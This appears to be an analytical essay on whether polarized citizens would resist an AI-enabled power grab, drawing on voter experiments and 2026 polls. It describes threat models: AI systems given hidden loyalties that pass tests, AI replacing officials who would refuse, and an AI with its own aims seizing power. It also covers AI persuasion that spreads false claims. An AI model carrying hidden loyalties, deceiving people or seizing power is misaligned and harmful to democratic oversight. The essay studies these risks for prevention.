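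In South Korea, the opposition could lift martial law on its own but needed votes from the president's party, the PPP, to impeach him. Lifting martial law took a majority of parliament's 300 members, or 151 votes. The opposition supplied 172 that night, and the PPP added 18. Impeachment took 200 votes, and the opposition had only 192, so it could not impeach him until a dozen PPP members joined in. If the PPP had controlled parliament, the opposition would have needed its help to lift martial law as well.

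Israel's opposition had no majority in parliament, and its protests delayed the government more than they stopped it. In July 2023, after six months of demonstrations, the coalition passed one part of its plan, a law that barred judges from striking down government decisions as unreasonable. The Supreme Court annulled that law in January 2024, by eight votes to seven.

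## Would a polarized public resist an AI-enabled seizure of power by its own side?

Netanyahu suspended his court legislation after Israeli unions called a general strike, and the soldiers South Korea's president sent to close parliament held back although they could have fired. Both leaders depended on people who could refuse to cooperate. In an AI-enabled power grab, a leader or small group illegitimately seizes or entrenches power by using AI systems for work that once needed many people's cooperation. Officials and soldiers would then be less able to stop it by refusing, so more would depend on ordinary citizens, including those who had voted for the leader. The experiments on voters tested smaller and more familiar violations, so applying their results to an AI-enabled power grab is mostly inference.

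### How AI could replace the people who refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that sufficiently advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over an established democracy by doing much of the work that now requires other people's cooperation. Today, a president who wants to stay in office after losing an election needs officers to pass on his orders, police to clear the streets and civil servants to keep the government running. Any of them can refuse, stall or warn the press.

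They describe three ways this could happen. A head of government or a military commander could replace staff with AI systems that obey only him. People who build AI could give their systems a hidden loyalty. Those systems would pass every test and work normally until their makers wanted to use them. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and gain a large advantage over everyone else in planning, cyberattacks and persuasion.

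A simple calculation shows why the number of people matters. Suppose a plan needs *n* people, each of whom has a probability *r* of refusing, and one refusal is enough to expose it. If they decide independently,

chance that nobody refuses = (1 − *r*)ⁿ

If each person has a 5 percent chance of refusing, a secret plan that needs 100 people has only a 0.6 percent chance of escaping exposure, while one that needs 10 people has a 60 percent chance. A politician who loses 5 percent of his voters, by contrast, has little to fear from an election.

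Polarization could lower *r*, each person's chance of refusing, and AI could lower *n*, the number of people needed. If strong partisanship cut *r* to 1 percent, the plan with 100 people would have a 37 percent chance of staying secret, and the one with 10 people would have a 90 percent chance. Real staff don't decide independently, since they watch their colleagues and a careful leader picks loyalists, and one refusal often isn't enough to stop a plan. But a leader who needs fewer people can choose them more carefully, so these complications mostly strengthen the argument that needing fewer people makes a power grab easier.

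### Objections to the scenario

The most obvious objection is that, although AI systems can do a good deal of office work, no government could yet use them to run its police or army without people. A takeover by a handful of people would therefore require future systems. A partial takeover could come sooner, because AI might let a government watch its critics with far fewer analysts long before it could replace soldiers.

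A leader also needs people's help to replace people with AI. Legislators have to approve the money, companies have to sell the systems, and existing staff have to install them. All of them can refuse during this process, so refusal may still matter, but it would have to come earlier than it would without AI.

In a dispute in early 2026, the AI company Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its model for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon barred the model, according to Rocco (2026) in *New Poll*. The Trump administration also declared the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued, the advocacy group Demand Progress reported. Nobody was seizing power in this case, but it shows that a company, like an official, can withhold cooperation, and that a government can punish it for doing so. The refusal would achieve little if a competitor sold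 the government the same thing.

Another objection, raised by a reader in a discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* on the forum LessWrong, is that someone who seizes power with AI has to rely on it and can't easily use humans to keep it under control. An AI with aims of its own could then take power for itself. This risk might deter a cautious leader, but a reckless one could ignore it, and the public would be no better off if the AI did take power.

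### What happened when parties used AI to deceive voters

*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2025) reports an experiment from the 2024 American election campaign on a much milder misuse of AI. The experiment tested whether voters punish a party whose candidates use AI to deceive people.

In the first survey, in April 2024, 1,199 Americans answered questions about 15 ways in which campaigns use AI. Between 64 and 70 percent said that each deceptive use, such as fake videos of an opponent or fake grassroots messages, violated campaign norms. But people disliked almost everything on the list, and 48 percent objected even to campaigns using AI to decide where to spend their resources.

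The main test followed in late June, with 1,489 Democrats, 1,485 Republicans and 1,477 independents. A computer assigned each person to read about deceptive AI use by either Democratic or Republican candidates, or to read nothing. Partisans who read about their own side were more likely to see a norm violation than those who read nothing. But reading about a party's deceptive AI use did not make its own supporters, independents or members of the other party rate it less favorably.

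A result like this can mean that a study was too small to detect a change. Jungherr and colleagues therefore ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data can rule out an effect large enough to matter. They found no substantial shift in any group.

Jungherr and colleagues attribute the missing penalty partly to partisan loyalty and motivated reasoning. Their data suggest other causes too, because independents have no party to protect and Republicans have good reason to think worse of Democrats who cheat, yet neither group reacted. Perhaps people blamed the candidates rather than the whole party, or assumed that both parties do the same. Opponents may also have already rated the party so low that their ratings could hardly fall further.

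The AI experiment provides limited evidence about resistance because it asked respondents to rate parties, not to vote against a deceptive candidate or to protest. Aarslew's respondents did turn against a party that cheated, but they had read about a stolen victory, while respondents in the AI experiment had read only a short text about campaign methods. The samples in the AI experiment were also not representative of American partisans.

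Respondents did react against the technology. In a separate experiment with 1,985 people, 38 percent of those who read about deceptive campaigning wanted an immediate halt to the development and use of powerful AI, compared with 29 percent of those who read nothing. In the later experiment, Democrats became more supportive of a halt whichever party had been deceptive. Jungherr and colleagues worry that this could lead to sweeping bans while the politicians responsible face no consequences. The reaction is also mildly encouraging for preventing power grabs, because voters who won't punish their own party may still support limits on what any party can do with AI.

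### What each party thinks of AI in the government's hands

Polls from 2026 show how far Republicans and Democrats agree on such limits. A Republican was president, so Republicans were answering questions about powers their own side held. Morning Consult polled 1,976 adults in February for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, which published the results in *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed Americans in February and March, and YouGov polled 1,003 citizens in June for *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026).

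| Percent who say that | Democrats | Republicans | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human should always make the final decision to use lethal force | 81 | 81 | ITIF |
| The government should have to disclose when and how it uses AI in its decisions | 82 | 81 | YouGov |
| Using AI to monitor Americans without a warrant violates the Constitution | 74 | 71 | ITIF |
| They worry that the government could use surveillance against political opponents | 84 | 61 | YouGov |
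| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 77 | 53 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| AI-powered mass surveillance is too dangerous | 63 | 45 | ITIF |
| Police should not use facial recognition | 53 | 31 | YouGov |
| They oppose using emergency laws to force AI companies to comply | 57 | 29 | ITIF |
| The government may monitor the online activity of people who attend protests | 13 | 60 | YouGov |
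| They approve of Trump's handling of surveillance | 4 | 69 | YouGov |

The parties agree on general principles but divide over particular uses and people. This resembles Krishnarajan's finding that people can hold a fixed idea of democracy and apply it unevenly. But the pattern may also be partly due to the questions themselves. People tend to say yes when asked whether they agree with a principle, and a question about protesters in June 2026 brings to mind people who were marching against Trump.

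These polls can't show whether Republicans accept monitoring because their own party does it. Republicans may trust the police more than Democrats do, whoever is president. In YouGov's poll, 45 percent of Republicans would let the government monitor gun owners online, compared with 41 percent of Democrats, even though gun owners are not a mainly Democratic group. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) suggests that the party in power may matter. It found that Democrats had come to doubt the government's ability to regulate AI more than Republicans did, a reversal of the earlier pattern. The change of president between the polls is a natural explanation, although Pew's poll doesn't test it. The experiments by Simonovits and colleagues, which varied the governing party, make that explanation more plausible.

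### What resistance would take

To resist a power grab by her own side, a citizen has to notice it, recognize it as a violation, oppose it although her side gains, do something about it, and do so while it can still make a difference. If we express each step as a share of the people who passed the one before,

share who resist in time = notice × recognize × oppose × act × in time

The table applies this to a leader's supporters and opponents, using invented percentages.

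| Step | Leader's supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 70 | 80 |
| Recognize a violation | 60 | 90 |
| Oppose it | 50 | 100 |
| Act | 30 | 30 |
| Act in time | 80 | 80 |
| All five | 5 | 17 |

If supporters and opponents each make up half of the public, about 11 percent of the public resists, and roughly three-quarters of the resisters are opponents. If the leader persuades all his supporters not to object, resistance falls to about 9 percent. If he instead moves so fast that only 40 percent of those who act do so in time, it falls to less than 6 percent, because speed stops opponents as well as supporters.

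The figures are not evidence about any real country, and the steps are not fully separate, since people who expect to fail may not act at all. But the comparison suggests that partisan tolerance may not be the greatest danger in an AI-enabled power grab. Secrecy, speed and fear of punishment would also hinder resistance by people who already think the leader is wrong.

### Would people notice?

Most experiments on voters don't test whether people notice violations, because the researchers tell respondents what the politician did. Real violations often go unnoticed, as did most of the state legislators' election denial in Porter and colleagues' study. While the government was threatening Anthropic, 56 percent of Americans in an ITIF poll said they had heard "not much" or nothing about the dispute, and only 12 percent had heard a lot.

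Partisans also perceive the same events differently. Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 46 percent of Republicans told YouGov that government surveillance had increased since Trump took office in 2025. A leader's supporters may be even less likely to accept reports of increased surveillance from a news channel they distrust.

AI could make a power grab harder to notice, mainly by reducing the number of insiders. The people who refuse an order are also the people who tell journalists about it, so a plan with fewer participants has fewer potential sources. A hidden loyalty in an AI system would be especially hard to discover, because even staff who used the system every day would see nothing unusual. Experiments on voters don't apply to a violation that nobody knows about.

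Complete secrecy would be difficult, though. A government that replaced thousands of officials would leave evidence behind in contracts, budgets and the unemployed officials themselves. Many Americans already suspect the government of surveillance. In YouGov's poll, 57 percent thought it was using facial recognition on citizens in public, and about a third thought it was being used on them. People who always suspect the worst may miss a real change, but their suspicion should at least make them readier to believe a whistleblower.

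### Would they recognize a violation?

Most voters know that closing the other party's polling stations is undemocratic. Fewer have a settled view on whether a president may replace a ministry's lawyers with an AI system that only his office controls. Doing so may be legal, and he can call it a way to save money.

An honest reformer might propose the same thing for that reason, so a would-be autocrat who copies him gives voters little evidence of his own intentions, as in the model by Chiopris and colleagues. The difference between the two appears only when the system carries out an order that the lawyers would have refused.

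Some Republicans probably accept, in the abstract, that the government can compel AI companies, but reject it once they hear that the government could analyze citizens' personal data. In ITIF's poll from early 2026, 54 percent of Republicans supported using emergency laws to make AI companies comply with the government. In a poll that Demand Progress published that March, 52 percent of Republicans thought the government should not be able to force the companies to give it unrestricted access for analyzing citizens' personal data. The comparison is loose because the samples and questions differ and Demand Progress campaigns on the issue.

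The leader's critics can therefore help people recognize a violation by saying plainly what an AI system does and to whom. Such explanations had only a slight effect in the study *Party over Democracy?*, but people may need them more when the violation is new to them. But if almost half of Americans object even to a campaign using AI to plan its spending, the public may have trouble telling a serious warning from general dislike of the technology.

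### Would they oppose it when their side gains?

In most of the experiments, the majority of partisans stayed with a violator from their own side. In the formula used earlier, a voter does so if

*P* + *D* > δ(1 − *q*)

that is, if policy (*P*) and dislike of the other party (*D*) outweigh democracy (δ), discounted by the chance that the other party would break the rules too (*q*).

AI could change this comparison by making the leader's side more rewarding. The voter in the earlier example had *P* = 0.05, *D* = 0.03, δ = 0.12 and *q* = 0, so she defected. If AI raised the government's income and the leader shared it with his supporters, *P* might rise to 0.10. The left side would then be 0.13, and she would stay. This works only if she thinks the other party would take the money away. Past experiments also give some reason to doubt that benefits make voters more tolerant. Competence did not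 protect violators in Frederiksen's experiment, and neither did direct payments in the Hungarian one. But neither study tested benefits as large as a major AI-driven boom might provide.

A leader could also raise *q* by telling his supporters that the other party will seize power with AI unless he does it first. This would be hard to disprove, because nobody can check what a future government would do. Braley and colleagues' findings suggest that this kind of fear makes people more willing to break the rules themselves. The accusations in Bor and Mazepus's experiments added little support, but they were familiar ones, and a new threat might frighten people more.

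AI can also persuade people directly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people compete to change British participants' views on political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. AI moved them about 13 points further than a chat on a neutral topic did. Elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and done paid research on them, moved people 8.3 points, and professional canvassers moved them 6.9. Among participants who had opposed the policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans, depending on the group.

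AI seems to have persuaded people more than the debaters did because it wrote more. It sent replies of 294 words in under a second, while the debaters needed about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to a human length and pace, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive the conversation was, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

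A leader with such a system could give every doubtful supporter a long, patient and partly false defense of his actions. It is uncertain whether this would work, because the participants were discussing policies, and none of them had to excuse a violation by their own party. People may hold their views about court powers more or less firmly than their choice of whom to vote for. Kim and colleagues' chatbot left Americans' views of undemocratic practices unchanged, but its conversations were short and it wasn't meant to change those views.

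The leader's opponents could use the same technology to argue against him. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides have equal access, the companies that control the systems could favor one side by choosing which positions their models will argue for. A leader who controlled or intimidated those companies would therefore have an advantage. He would still have to get people to talk to the system. The study's participants had volunteered, but few voters would spend fifteen minutes discussing emergency powers with a government chatbot.

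### Would they act?

Far more Americans disapprove of a president's conduct than protest against it, and AI could widen that gap by making protest more dangerous. A government that can identify everyone in a crowd and search their messages can punish more of them, which makes protesting more risky (a higher *c* in Fearon's game). If machines guard the government's buildings and keep its offices running, bringing it down also takes more protesters (a higher *k*).

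Surveillance may discourage some people even if the government never punishes anyone. A quarter of the citizens in YouGov's poll, including 28 percent of Democrats and 21 percent of Republicans, said they had at some point held back a post or message because they thought the government might be monitoring it. These self-reports are unreliable, but they suggest that the effect isn't confined to the president's opponents.

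A Republican leader's voters would be unlikely to stop him from monitoring protesters, since 60 percent of Republicans find this acceptable. He could therefore make protest riskier for his opponents and lose few supporters.

AI might weaken strikes more than other forms of resistance. The Israeli general strike put pressure on the government because the country needed the strikers' work. If AI did much of that work, a strike of the same size would do less damage. The voter experiments can't measure this loss, because people could be just as willing to strike and still achieve less.

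AI could also help protesters translate, organize and find lawyers. An undecided citizen might be more likely to join a protest if AI gave her good information about how many others were going. Whether AI made protest easier on balance would depend on who controlled the networks it ran on.

### Would they act while it still matters?

The next election may come too late to stop a leader who needs only weeks to replace the people who could refuse his orders.

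AI persuasion would also matter more in a fast power grab, because its effects would have less time to fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after their conversations and found that AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is a serious weakness for a campaign that starts a year before an election, but it would be a small problem for a leader who only needs his supporters to hesitate for a month.

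The hardest problem is that the best time to resist may be before the leader has done anything most people would call a violation. While a government is still installing AI systems, its officials, suppliers and soldiers can stop it by refusing to help. Once the leader uses the systems to ignore a court or an election, everyone can recognize the violation, but the people who could have refused may already have been replaced. A ruler who has only tilted elections still needs people to work for him afterwards, but one with AI systems that obey him might not.

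How serious this is depends on how quickly AI can replace people. Governments buy equipment slowly, and building enough robots to police a country would take years even if the software were ready, so the public would have several elections in which to object. Software that replaces officials could spread much faster, because a government only has to give it access to the computers those officials already use.

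### The case for expecting resistance

The optimistic case can hold even if partisans are little more principled than the experiments found. In a closely divided country, about half of the public already opposes the leader, and partisan hostility makes these opponents more alert to what he does. The reversal that Pew Research Center found suggests that whichever party is out of power distrusts the government's handling of AI. If so, the partisan double standard is useful because part of the public is always watching the government. Opponents can also win with few defectors from the leader's party, as they may have done in Poland in 2023, and a leader who frightens them with AI may bring more of them to the polls.

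An open AI-enabled takeover would also be far more blatant than most of the violations researchers have tested. In both Aarslew's and Yeung's experiments, partisans reacted more strongly to blatant or severe acts. A leader who replaced the army with machines and canceled an election would be asking his supporters to give up much more than a candidate who wants to close some polling stations does. South Korean conservatives later rallied to their president, which shows that such a reaction may not last, but parliament had lifted martial law long before then.

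The leader's own supporters may also have a stake in resisting. In the formula, a voter stays loyal because the leader gives her policies she likes. He does so partly because he needs her vote, and a ruler who could govern without voters, soldiers or taxpayers would have less reason to keep his promises. If supporters understood this, they would expect a lower *P* as he became more secure. None of the experiments told respondents that their candidate might stop needing them, so nobody knows how many the argument would persuade. But it would give partisans a selfish reason to defend democracy, unlike the usual appeals to principle.

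The public can also object before there is a leader to defend. When voters decide on a rule that binds every government, they don't have to desert their party or help the other one. *P* and *D* therefore have much less influence, as they do in a protest against a single bill. The polls are most encouraging about rules of this kind. Four in five people in each party want human control over lethal force and disclosure of how the government uses AI, and a majority in each party thinks the government has regulated AI too little. These views also look fairly stable. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports that 65 percent of Americans thought there was too little regulation in one survey and 68 percent did in another four months later. In the poll that Rocco describes, which an advocacy group commissioned, 76 percent were concerned that AI could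 enable unprecedented surveillance of Americans.

Rules like these could restore some of the protection that human refusal used to provide. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers prohibit using their AI systems for coups, check the systems for hidden loyalties, and share access to the most capable ones widely enough that no small group controls them. If AI systems reliably rejected unlawful orders, a leader would gain much less by replacing officials with them.

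Respondents give up nothing by supporting a rule in a poll, as with support for democracy in general, and their support may split along party lines once a president objects. There are signs of this in the Anthropic dispute. Sixty-five percent of Republicans agreed that technology companies have a responsibility to limit how customers use their products, even if the government wants otherwise. When ITIF's pollsters spelled out that this could mean banning domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, 43 percent of Republicans still thought AI companies should be allowed to set such limits. Among Republicans who had heard of the dispute, 44 percent thought national security required the penalties against Anthropic, while 39 percent called them government overreach even though their own president was on the other side.
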